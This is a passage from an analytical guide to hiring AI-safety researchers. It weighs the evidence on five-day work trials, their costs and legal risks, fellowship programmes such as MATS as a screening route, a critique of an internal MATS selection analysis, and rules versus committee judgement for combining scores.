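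Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what people can do when they know they are being assessed and only have to try hard for a short time, from *typical performance*, what they do in an ordinary month. Suppose one researcher's best work is worth 100 points and another's 80. A four-hour test will favour the first. But if the first usually works at 60% of her best and the second at 90%, their ordinary output is 60 and 72, so the second is the better hire.

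A trial only partly solves this problem. Most people can work hard for five days to get a job they want, so the institute will see effort somewhere between the candidate's normal and her best. But some habits are hard to change even for a week, such as keeping usable notes, rerunning a surprising result, or admitting that the previous day's graph was wrong.

A trial can also show how someone responds to criticism. A supervisor can point out a flaw on the third day and see what the candidate has done about it by the fifth. Colleagues can see how long the candidate stays stuck before asking for help. Candidates also learn about the job, and someone who finds the supervisor impossible to work with or the daily work dull can withdraw before giving up another post.

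### Where the figure of 0.44 comes from

The usual figure for the validity of a "job tryout" is 0.44, which would put it slightly above the revised estimate for structured interviews. Hunter and Hunter took this figure from Marvin Dunnette's 1972 report for the American Petroleum Institute on jobs relevant to oil refining. It is an average of 20 correlations, which may come from fewer than 20 studies. For most of the other methods they compare, Hunter and Hunter give the number of people tested or the spread of the results, but for tryouts they give neither. They also don't report how long the tryouts lasted.

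They even classify tryouts in two ways. Their summary of Dunnette's results lists tryouts among the methods that work only for people already trained for the job, but their final comparison puts them among the methods for entry-level jobs, where training comes after hiring.

Hunter and Hunter found the tryout's validity of 0.44 surprisingly low and attributed this to the *halo effect*, in which a supervisor's general impression of someone colours every rating. They calculated that if one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.60, a perfectly measured tryout would have a validity of 0.44/√0.60, or 0.57. Perfect measurement is impossible, but employers could add a second supervisor's independent rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this would raise the reliability to 0.75 and the validity from 0.44 to about 0.49.

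The figure could also be too high if the same supervisor judged both the tryout and the later job performance, as happened in the faulty work-sample studies that averaged 0.69. Hunter and Hunter don't say who gave the later ratings.

The tryouts in this literature also differ greatly from a research trial. The employer typically hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short. It sees far more of each person than it would in a week, and the people it compares differ from one another far more than three finalists who have passed several tests. So 0.44 is weak evidence about tryouts in general and almost none about a five-day trial for researchers.

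In a study of 140 managers covered in the same review, supervisors' ratings of current performance correlated at 0.38 with performance ratings three years later. Their ratings of potential correlated at 0.51 with later ratings of potential, but at only 0.08 with later performance. The supervisors seem to have agreed about who looked promising without being right about who would do good work. Someone supervising a trial should therefore score the candidate's work rather than their potential.

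Colleagues can be good judges of a candidate if they have seen enough. Ratings by peers had an average validity of 0.49 across 31 correlations and 8,202 people. In one study of 324 US Navy midshipmen, ratings from classmates who saw each other every day had an uncorrected validity of 0.30. Ratings from summer cruises, where the men worked in different parts of the ship, had a validity of 0.23, even though the cruises resembled their future jobs more closely. The difference is small, but it suggests asking for scores only from people who worked with the candidate.

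### Internships as trial employment

Firms use temporary work to screen people on a much larger scale. *Exploration for Human Capital* (Kuhnen and Oyer, 2016) studied three cohorts of MBA students at a leading American business school, from 2007 to 2009. Most students there intern in the summer between their two years, and the firm can then offer them a permanent job. The data cover 1,482 students, 383 firms and 30,783 applications for internships and full-time jobs.

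Kuhnen and Oyer studied how firms deal with uncertainty about whether someone suits their industry. They divided employers into 60 narrow industries and checked whether each applicant had worked in the firm's industry before business school. About 89% of internship applications came from people who hadn't. The school required firms to post salaries before they saw any candidates, so firms couldn't offer these newcomers less to make up for the risk. Starting salaries for a given full-time job didn't depend on the person's grades or experience.

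The firms were more willing to take a chance on people without industry experience for internships than for permanent jobs. Applicants with industry experience had 1.66 times the odds of an internship offer (the chance of an offer divided by the chance of none) that other applicants had, and 2.38 times the odds of a full-time offer. These figures are adjusted for grades, the firm's size and prestige, and several other differences. The full-time ratio was about the same, 2.45, among people who had spent the summer in a different industry, so recent internships in the same industry don't seem to explain why it was higher than the ratio for internships.

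The gap was widest for full-time jobs at less prestigious firms, where experience multiplied the odds by 3.57, compared with 1.74 at prestigious ones. Kuhnen and Oyer think less prestigious firms are more cautious because they would find it harder to replace a bad hire. They acknowledge that the difference could instead arise because prestigious firms attract newcomers who are more able in ways that grades don't capture.

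At the end of the summer, 63% of the interns with industry experience received a full-time offer, against 40% of the others. The firms had apparently tried out many newcomers and decided against them, which they could do by letting the internship end. But the percentages don't prove that the firms had learned who fitted. Experienced interns may just have known the work better, as Kuhnen and Oyer point out. Some firms may also have liked an intern but lacked the budget, and this could explain many of the missing offers, since the years 2007 to 2009 included a financial crisis.

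The study also measures offers, not later performance, so it is good evidence that employers value a trial and act on it, but it can't show that they choose better people as a result. A physicist moving into AI safety resembles the MBA students who switched industries, and a trial might get her a chance that a cautious employer would otherwise refuse. But a whole summer is closer to a research fellowship than to a five-day trial, and a firm learns much more from a summer than from five days.

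### How to run a five-day trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, uses a shorter trial. METR's *Careers* lists five possible hiring steps: a coding screen, take-home tests, technical interviews, behavioural interviews and an in-person work trial that typically lasts about two days. Candidates usually go through several of these. METR pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses travel and lodging. *Careers* doesn't give the rate of pay or explain how METR scores the trial.

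If the institute has three finalists for one post, it needs a trial project that someone can finish in a week and that still leaves room for judgment. It might give the candidates the records of an experiment in which a model's scores dropped suddenly and ask them to find out why. If the institute has already solved the problem, it can give everyone the same project and will recognise a wrong answer that sounds convincing. It should first check how much of the project an AI model can do alone. A live project is more realistic, but the second candidate may benefit from the first one's work, and confidential data could leave with the two people who don't get the job.

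One named supervisor should be responsible for each trial, preferably the same person for all three. Otherwise one candidate may get four hours of help while another waits days for a password. The supervisor should write the scoring guide before the first candidate arrives. For response to feedback, a candidate might score 1 for ignoring a criticism, 3 for making the requested change, and 5 for working out what else the criticism affects. A candidate who shows with evidence that the criticism is mistaken might also score 5, so that the guide doesn't reward obedience.

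Every candidate should get feedback at the same point, perhaps at noon on the third day. The feedback should be specific enough to act on, such as "you haven't ruled out a change in the test questions". On the last day, the candidate presents the work and hands over the code and notes.

Supervisors tend to favour candidates they have helped, because they have come to like them and because the finished work contains some of the supervisors' own ideas. A short log of who gave what help makes this influence easier to see. As with a work sample, a second rater should mark the written work independently, without seeing the candidate's name.

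Like a timed test, a week-long project favours people who work fast over those who check carefully. To reduce this bias, the scoring guide can include marks for checks that found nothing wrong. The supervisor can also ask what the candidate would do with another three months, which lets a slower thinker show a good plan. The trial is still one project on one topic, so the result depends partly on luck, as it does with a single work-sample task.

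Finally, the institute should tell candidates the date of its decision and keep to it. Supervisors dislike turning away someone they have worked beside, and an open-ended trial lets them put it off while they gradually lower their standards. If the three finalists come in separate weeks, the first waits at least two weeks for an answer and may accept another job in the meantime. Bringing them in together avoids this delay but makes it harder to see how they cooperate, since they are competing for one post.

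### What it costs and what it might gain

The table uses the earlier rates of $75 an hour for candidates and $150 an hour for staff. The hours and travel costs are guesses.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for three finalists, 40 hours each | $9,000 |
| Supervisor, 10 hours per finalist | $4,500 |
| Travel and lodging, $1,500 per finalist | $4,500 |
| Designing the project and scoring guide, 10 hours | $1,500 |
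| Second rater, 3 hours per finalist | $1,350 |
| Total | $20,850 |

A two-day trial would save $5,400 in pay and perhaps half the supervision, but much of the remaining cost would stay the same, so it would still cost about $13,000. Giving the five-day trial to all 60 applicants would cost nearly $390,000.

To estimate the benefit, suppose the three finalists have equal scores from the earlier stages, which had a combined validity of 0.4. Their job performance will still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.92, because the earlier stages predicted little of it. The best of three people drawn from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If trial scores correlate at 0.3 with the remaining differences in performance, choosing the top scorer gains 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.3, or about 0.23 standard deviations. With an SDy of $60,000, that is worth about $14,000 a year.

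The trial would therefore lose money if the hire left after one year, but gain about $42,000 before costs if they stayed for three. Over three years, it breaks even at a correlation of only 0.15. This break-even point is more useful than the 0.3 correlation, which can't be taken from the oil-refining figures. The gain is also smaller if one finalist is already well ahead, because the trial is then less likely to change the decision.

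### People who can't attend

A recent graduate between jobs can easily spend a week on a trial. Someone with a job has to use a week's holiday, and their contract may forbid outside work or give their employer rights to what they produce. Parents may lack childcare, particularly if the trial is in another city. In the United States, people on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, may work only for employers that sponsor them.

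These losses can cancel out the benefit. If one of three equally good finalists can't come, the trial's expected gain falls from 0.23 standard deviations to about 0.16. If the missing finalist led the others by more than about 0.4 standard deviations on the earlier tests, the institute would do better to hire her without a trial. A lead of 0.4 is worth 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16 standard deviations of expected performance, which equals the expected gain from the trial, and the institute would save the $20,850.

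An institute can make the trial easier to attend by running it remotely, spreading it over several weekends, or cutting it to two days. It can also replace the trial for some candidates with a longer technical interview and more calls to former supervisors. It should then compare candidates by their forecast job performance rather than their total scores, so that no one loses points for missing the trial.

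### Why unpaid trials are risky

Making the trial unpaid would save $9,000, but it might be illegal. American federal law requires employers to pay employees at least the minimum wage, and someone called a candidate or a contractor may still legally be an employee. To decide whether an unpaid intern is an employee, courts ask who benefits most from the arrangement. An institute that uses a candidate's code in its own research would have trouble arguing that the candidate benefits most. According to British government guidance, people on a trial longer than a day are likely to be entitled to the minimum wage in all but very exceptional circumstances.

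Making the trial unpaid doesn't solve the visa problem either, because unpaid work can still count as unauthorised employment. The institute should get legal advice before it invites the candidate, and agree in writing on the pay, the hours and who owns the results.

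## Research fellowships as screening for AI safety jobs

A research fellowship lets an employer judge people on months of work instead of five days, and another organisation often pays for it. The fellow gets a stipend to work on a project under an experienced researcher, called a mentor. The mentor sees how good the fellow is at research as the fellow learns to do it.

Fellowships train and screen researchers through the same steps. MATS planned its summer 2026 programme to last 12 weeks. Fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, check in regularly with the mentor and a research manager, and present a poster at the end. When a mentor points out a weakness in the plan, the fellow learns about planning, and the mentor sees whether the next version is better. The mentor may also see how the fellow copes when an experiment fails for weeks.

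Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. In spring 2024, under slightly different rules, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, so this second screen is far less selective than admission.

### How four programmes compare

Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offers part-time projects online. The table is based mainly on figures from MATS, Anthropic, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* and SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

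| Programme | Length | Admission rate | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | About 5.5% in summer 2026 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | None given | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| Astra | 5 months | None given | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week | 13% to 33% in autumn 2025 | Some found jobs in AI safety |

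Astra pays $8,400 a month. MATS pays $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and offers $19,200 for the whole winter 2027 programme, with housing and food on top. Anthropic lists its stipend in the job description. SPAR is part-time and remote, so people may be able to do it alongside a job or a degree.

The employment figures aren't comparable. Anthropic's 35% covers only fellows who joined Anthropic, while the MATS and Astra figures include jobs across the field. Astra's 80% comes from a single early cohort.

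SPAR reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. If each application had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 50%. It may be lower because mentors tend to want the same people, or because applicants write worse applications when they write many.

For winter 2027, MATS will give each fellow a stipend and computing time worth $43,200 in total. That is about twice the estimated cost of a five-day trial for three finalists, and an employer that later hires the fellow doesn't have to pay any of it.

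### How employers use mentors' judgement

Many mentors work for the organisations likely to hire their fellows. Anthropic's fellows work with Anthropic researchers, and Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join organisations taking part in the programme. The person making the hiring decision may have been the candidate's mentor, or can ask a colleague who has worked with the candidate for months.

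Other employers rely on references, but mentors are usually generous. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue, and the average answer was 8.1 out of 10. More specific questions distinguished better between fellows. The mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation.

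One mentor's opinion can also affect several decisions in a row. For one Astra stream, Constellation planned to choose some junior applicants, such as MATS alumni, on their previous mentors' recommendations. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages applicants to include a referee from Constellation's network. So a mentor who overrates a fellow may help that person get an extension, a second fellowship and then a job. The employer sees apparent successes that all depend partly on the same mentor's mistake. Getting a separate opinion from the research manager, or marking the research plan anonymously, would reduce this risk.

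### An unsigned analysis of five MATS cohorts

MATS (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, is the most detailed account of how a fellowship chooses people. It is dated 10 May and unsigned, and no page on MATS's website seems to present it. It uses applicants' records and refers to "our composite", so it probably comes from inside the organisation.

The analysis also appears machine-assisted and unreviewed. Its notes mention information saved to "project memory", which suggests an AI coding assistant. It states that the summer 2026 programme had just started, although MATS had scheduled it for June to August. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, one of its 31 parts, concludes that applicants whom mentors wanted had visibly higher scores on a policy writing test, but its table gives both groups an average of 3.2. The tables are therefore more reliable than the conclusions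 drawn from them, though they may also contain errors.

Summer 2026 was the first intake in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each *stream*, meaning one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, had done most of its own reviewing. About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and later scored the others against written guides. For the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI systems, these scores went into a composite:

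composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was weighted 50% for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. The research skills score also depended on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. Directly relevant experience got full credit, experience in a neighbouring area 85%, and distant experience 60%. A physicist moving into AI safety could therefore lose 40% of her research skills score before any mentor saw her application.

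The top 600 or so went on to the mentors, who interviewed and tested some of them and ranked those they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people. The detailed tables, however, show 791 people reaching mentors in the empirical track alone. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes part of the difference to more than a hundred lower-scoring applicants whom MATS had added. Mentors ranked about 11% of these applicants, so a strict cutoff would have excluded some people they wanted.

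### What predicted the mentors' choices

The analysis measures most predictions by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.70 means that successful applicants averaged about 0.7 standard deviations above the others, and 0.78 means about 1.1.

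For summer 2026, an applicant counts as successful if at least one stream ranked them. The composite had an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but this figure is partly circular because most applicants below the cutoff never reached a mentor who could rank them. Among applicants who did reach a mentor, the AUC was 0.68.

A *research-taste test*, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction, predicted which applicants mentors would rank about as well as the composite did. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the test and 0.62 for the composite among the same 393 people. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. MATS flagged another 24 people for misusing AI. They scored as well as the top group on average, but mentors ranked only three of them.

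The test's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the composite, so the two together should predict better than either alone. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, combining them raises the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the margin of error just includes zero improvement. The analysis suggests keeping only one of the test's two parts because they overlap. That seems unwise because it would make the test less reliable. The parts correlate at 0.64, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the full test has a reliability of about 0.78, compared with 0.64 for one part alone.

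MATS tried to measure commitment by asking applicants to rank AI risks and comparing their order with a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15% of applicants in the top fifth for agreement with that order, and 4% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors ranked them (AUC 0.53). But the risk-ranking score measures agreement with the programme's view of AI risk, so it can't settle the argument over whether fellows care enough about the field's aims. An applicant who is committed but disagrees with the programme could score as low as one who is indifferent.

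The data on references record where referees work, but not what they wrote. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 20% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7% of the rest. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows in the previous cohort with such a referee later got slightly better ratings, 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31, but knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee in academic AI research got lower ratings than the others, 7.18 against 7.67, even though applicants with such referees were more likely to be ranked in summer 2026. There were only 86 fellows, so neither gap in ratings is firm evidence.

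Mentors could see some of this information when they made their choices. A high AUC may therefore mean only that a score influenced them or matched what they already thought. To find out whether the score predicts good research, we need to measure research quality later.

The closest thing to an independent check on the composite is a five-hour take-home test for a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 people who finished the test. Their scores correlated at 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with a separate coding test, and neither correlation is clearly different from zero. All 87 had already passed the composite cutoff and the stream's own review, so range restriction will have lowered the correlations, and the result is only weak evidence against the composite.

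### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. The analysis uses the average of the four ratings as its main measure of performance.

*Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that the four ratings rise and fall together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 60% to 69% of their variance, depending on the cohort. It suggests that the halo effect is the more likely explanation, but its data can't distinguish this from some fellows really being better at everything.

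Many mentors also have only one or two fellows to compare, since a recent cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Averaging the four ratings doesn't correct for how strict or generous each mentor is.

MATS also has other reviewers grade each fellow's research plan. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials stand for two versions of the plan) reports correlations between these grades and the mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The grades also barely predicted whether fellows later published. The grades and ratings may capture different qualities, or both may be very noisy. Either way, an employer who sees only one of them could get a very different impression of a fellow than the other would give.

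The ratings don't reliably show whether fellows have improved over time, because mentors may expect more as the field grows. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds no visible improvement when MATS introduced some central review in cohort 9. Yet its table shows the average rating rising from 7.16 to 7.52 and the share of fellows rated 8 or above rising from 25% to 40%. The increases might reflect better selection, better applicants or more lenient mentors.

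### The coding-test finding

For several years MATS used a coding test from the company CodeSignal to help choose its fellows. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026:

| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
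| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high coding test scores were more likely to be admitted, but mentors rated those admitted no better than the other fellows. The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

(The AUCs may be slightly too high for a dull reason. The analysis gave a score of 0 to anyone caught cheating, and those people presumably had little chance of admission.)

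Each correlation is very uncertain by itself, with a margin of error of about ±0.24 for 70 fellows. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.06. The combined data don't show that good coders did worse, but they make it unlikely that coding scores had a substantial positive correlation with ratings *among the people admitted*.

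The correlation could be higher among all applicants, because the programme admits people with poor scores only if something else about them is impressive. Graduate schools do the same with admission test scores.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, among all applicants, mentors' ratings correlate at 0.15 with the coding score and at 0.40 with the rest of the application as a whole, and that these two predictors are unrelated. Suppose also that MATS admits the top 12% by a weighted sum of the two, which correlates at 0.45 with the coding score. The coding score would then predict admission with an AUC of about 0.74, close to the real figures.

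The total correlates with mentors' ratings at 0.45 × 0.15 + √(1 − 0.45²) × 0.40, or about 0.42. Admitting the top 12% removes about 82% of the variance in the total. In standard scores, this lowers the covariance between coding and ratings by 0.82 × 0.45 × 0.42, so among the fellows it is

0.15 − 0.82 × 0.45 × 0.42 ≈ −0.01

Looking only at admitted fellows completely hides the coding score's predictive value. Among them, coding correlates at about −0.6 with everything else that got them admitted, so weaker coders tend to be stronger in other ways.

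If the coding score's validity were 0.30 instead, the same model would produce a correlation of about 0.15 among the fellows, well outside the range consistent with the data. The highest validity that fits under these assumptions is a little over 0.2. The test could therefore be modestly useful, but selection effects are unlikely to be masking a very good test, unless mentors' ratings are so noisy that nothing could predict them well.

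The separate ratings give some support to the idea that fellows made up for weaknesses in one area with strengths in another. Coding scores were almost unrelated to domain skill and research execution, but their correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The pooled correlation is about −0.25, which is unlikely to be chance. The analysis doesn't discuss this pattern because its aim was to find ratings that the coding test predicts well. One explanation is that MATS admitted some people mainly for their coding and others mainly for their commitment. Another is that good coders in the whole applicant pool cared less about the mission. In either case, mentors who doubted a fellow's commitment could have rated their research lower too, through a halo effect, which would hide some of the benefit of being a good coder.

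In one small test in summer 2026, MATS sent 14 applicants to mentors because of their coding scores, although their composite scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 regular applicants with the lowest composite scores. Mentors evidently valued the coders more, but this result is again about selection, and those 14 regular applicants were easy to beat.

So the finding doesn't show that MATS could drop the test without loss. All the fellows in the data got in through a process that used it, and nobody knows how mentors would rate people admitted without regard to coding. If the test has some validity among applicants, ignoring it would let in more people who can't code well enough and have no other strength to compensate. But the finding does undermine treating a high coding score as a sign that a *fellow* will do well, so an employer choosing between two MATS alumni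 shouldn't give much weight to their coding scores.

MATS still uses coding tests. Applicants to the empirical track for winter 2027 take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and those who reach the coding test can expect it to take three to five hours. Stage 1 also includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, in effect a short cognitive test.

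### How much applications explain

The analysis also gives "at most ~25%" as the share of variance in mentors' ratings that applications explain. But *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives 8% for cohort 7, 34% for cohort 8 and 26% for cohort 9, so two of its three results exceed that maximum.

The 34% is too high. The analysis fitted up to nine pieces of information about the fellows, such as education and publication record, to the same ratings it was explaining, and such a fit always picks up some coincidences. With nine predictors and the 67 fellows in cohort 8, even random numbers would explain about 14% of the variance. The standard adjustment for this lowers the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. All three are now below 25%, but 25% isn't a ceiling, because the adjusted figures are uncertain, cover only people who got in, and could rise with better questions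 or less noisy ratings.

If applications explain 12% of the variance in ratings, they correlate with ratings at about 0.35, roughly as well as an average work-sample test predicts job performance. The small percentage is therefore less discouraging than the analysis suggests when it calls fine distinctions between top applicants "largely guesswork".

Reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation seem to account for much of this. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* these four scores explained 16% and 18% of the variance in two cohorts, or about 12% in each after the same adjustment. A language model's counts of the skills each applicant was familiar with, had used or was expert in explained only about 1%. The summer 2026 system also had the language model produce fuller scores, so this isn't a fair test of that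 system. But MATS used it to reduce the field to about 600 people before anyone had checked the fuller scores against mentors' ratings.

*Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that the publication score also helped predict who would publish later, which is unsurprising. A programme that relied heavily on the score would favour people who had already had a chance to publish.

### Separating training from selection

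The high employment rates reported for fellowship alumni are hard to interpret. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. Of the 106 respondents whom the analysis could place in a cohort, about 95% reported working at an AI safety organisation, while MATS's website gives 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. Different dates and definitions may explain some of the gap, but alumni with good news may also have been more likely to respond. The job categories also overlap, since in one group 17 of 18 respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation and all 18 reported working at a leading AI company.

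Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These figures, from the analysis's own table, contradict its conclusion that people named skills less often than connections or credentials. All four could lead to a job, but skills make someone a better researcher, while a stronger CV and a reference mainly help employers recognise a good one. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These answers at least concern the programme's effect, but alumni can only guess how long the work would have taken without it.

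Even a perfect count of alumni jobs would not measure how many fellows work in AI safety because of the fellowship. Suppose 75% of fellows go on to work in the field. If 65% would have done so anyway, the fellowship made the difference for 10% of fellows, but if only 25% would have, it made the difference for half. A programme that admits one applicant in eighteen could report excellent results by selecting people who were already likely to get these jobs, even if it taught them nothing.

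An employer can hire good alumni whether they learned their skills at MATS or arrived with them, so it may not care much which is true. The difference matters more for the applicants MATS rejected. If selection explains most of the alumni's success, many rejected applicants close to the cutoff are probably just as good, and an employer that hires only former fellows overlooks them. If training explains most of it, those applicants are behind the alumni. When MATS was admitting about 15% of applicants, its chief executive wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

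MATS could find out by following up the applicants it rejects, especially those just below the cutoff. A lottery would be better still, and he has also made the case for one. MATS could admit the clear favourites as usual and draw lots among the applicants it can hardly tell apart. If it filled 58 places this way from 116 such applicants and later traced them all, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in the share working in the field. The fellows chosen by lot would probably be only slightly weaker than the ones MATS would have picked, judging by how well applications predict ratings.

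## Combining the evidence and checking whether it predicted performance

By the final stage, the institute has several scores for each candidate, and they often conflict. One finalist wrote the best work sample but gave a dull interview, while another did the reverse. The institute can rank them with a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores, or the hiring committee can read everything and decide who seems best overall. Employers mostly rely on the committee's judgment, although it is usually less accurate than a fixed rule.

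### Adding up two scores

Suppose a work sample has a validity of *r*₁, an interview has a validity of *r*₂, and the two sets of scores correlate at *r*₁₂. If the institute weights them as well as possible, the validity of the total is

*R* = √((*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²))

If the two methods are unrelated, *r*₁₂ is 0 and the square of the combined validity is the sum of the two squared validities. The more they overlap, the less the second one adds. With the average validities of 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews, and a guess of 0.3 for the correlation between them, the combined validity is 0.47.

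The best weights are about 0.22 for the work sample, from (*r*₁ − *r*₁₂*r*₂)/(1 − *r*₁₂²), and about 0.35 for the interview, from (*r*₂ − *r*₁₂*r*₁)/(1 − *r*₁₂²). A candidate with standard scores of +1.5 on the work sample and +0.5 in the interview therefore has a predicted standard score of about +0.5 for job performance.

The institute hardly needs these weights. If it adds the two standard scores, the validity is (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/√(2 + 2*r*₁₂), which also rounds to 0.47. If it gets the weights backwards and counts the work sample double, the validity is still 0.43.

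Adding raw marks is a much worse mistake. If the standard deviation is 12 points for the task marks and 0.8 for the interview scores, the task almost entirely determines the total, and validity drops to 0.35. Equal weights also work badly when one method is much weaker than the other. Adding an unstructured interview with a validity of 0.19 to the work sample at equal weight gives a combined validity of 0.32, slightly lower than that of the work sample alone.

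### Rules compared with judgement

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples in which researchers had compared a rule with expert judgement. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and saw at least as much information as the rule used. These are the average correlations with later outcomes:

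| Outcome | Samples | Fixed rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For some of the rules, researchers fitted the weights to the same people whose performance they were predicting. Such weights partly reflect coincidences in that group, so they predict less well for new applicants. The figures in the table are partly corrected for this. If an employer fitted the weights to one group and reused them on another, the 0.44 would fall to 0.40, and the advantage for promotion would disappear.

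The gap for job performance is probably smaller than the table suggests. The paper reports an average of 0.47 for the rules, but the nine results it lists average 0.38 when weighted by sample size, before any allowance for fitting the rules' weights to the data. The same calculation reproduces the paper's averages for judgement and for the other four outcomes, so either one of the listed results or the 0.47 is a mistake. In five of the nine samples, the rules weighted their inputs equally, so no weights had to be fitted. In those five, rules average 0.32 and judgement 0.22.

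An advantage of 0.1 is still large for something that costs nothing. Under the earlier assumptions, it is worth about $12,000 per hire per year. The rule also performed better in all nine samples.

The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A committee member might give a lot of weight to one candidate's publications and hardly any to another's. Suppose her average weights are ideal, but they vary enough that her ratings correlate at only 0.7 with the rule's. If her departures from the rule are unrelated to performance, her validity is 0.7 × 0.47, or 0.33, which is lower than that of the interview score alone. To match the rule's validity, her departures would have to correlate at about 0.22 with the differences in performance that the rule misses. According to Kuncel and colleagues, studies typically find that this correlation is zero or very small.

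This would also explain the results of *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020), which compared experts with randomly chosen weights in three sets of hiring data covering 847 people. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate reliably beat the experts. In two of the three datasets, the experts did no better than random weights that changed from one candidate to the next. Kausel and Jackson (2020) trace the idea to work from 1974, which found the same for student grades and psychiatric diagnoses.

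Averaging several people's judgements removes some of the inconsistency. Three committee members like the one above, rating independently, would together reach about 0.41.

### Managers who overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for job applicants but let managers overrule it. The firms were hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and the test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the typical worker who left had stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

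Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 recruiters made an exception, meaning that they hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. People hired by a recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed about 6% less time than those hired by colleagues at the same location with similar applicants.

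The data don't include job offers, so some hires counted as exceptions may not have been exceptions. A recruiter might have hired a yellow applicant only after all the green ones had declined. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. They also tracked applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

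Exceptions had no clear effect on output per hour in the six firms with data on it, which gives little support to the possibility that recruiters were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

It is uncertain how far this applies to research. The recruiters didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The workers also did a single simple task, each working alone. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs. They cite the study of NIH grants, in which reviewers' scores helped predict citations even after allowing for applicants' earlier publications. But the NIH ranks proposals by those scores and mostly follows the ranking, so it uses reviewers' judgement to score proposals and a rule to choose between them.

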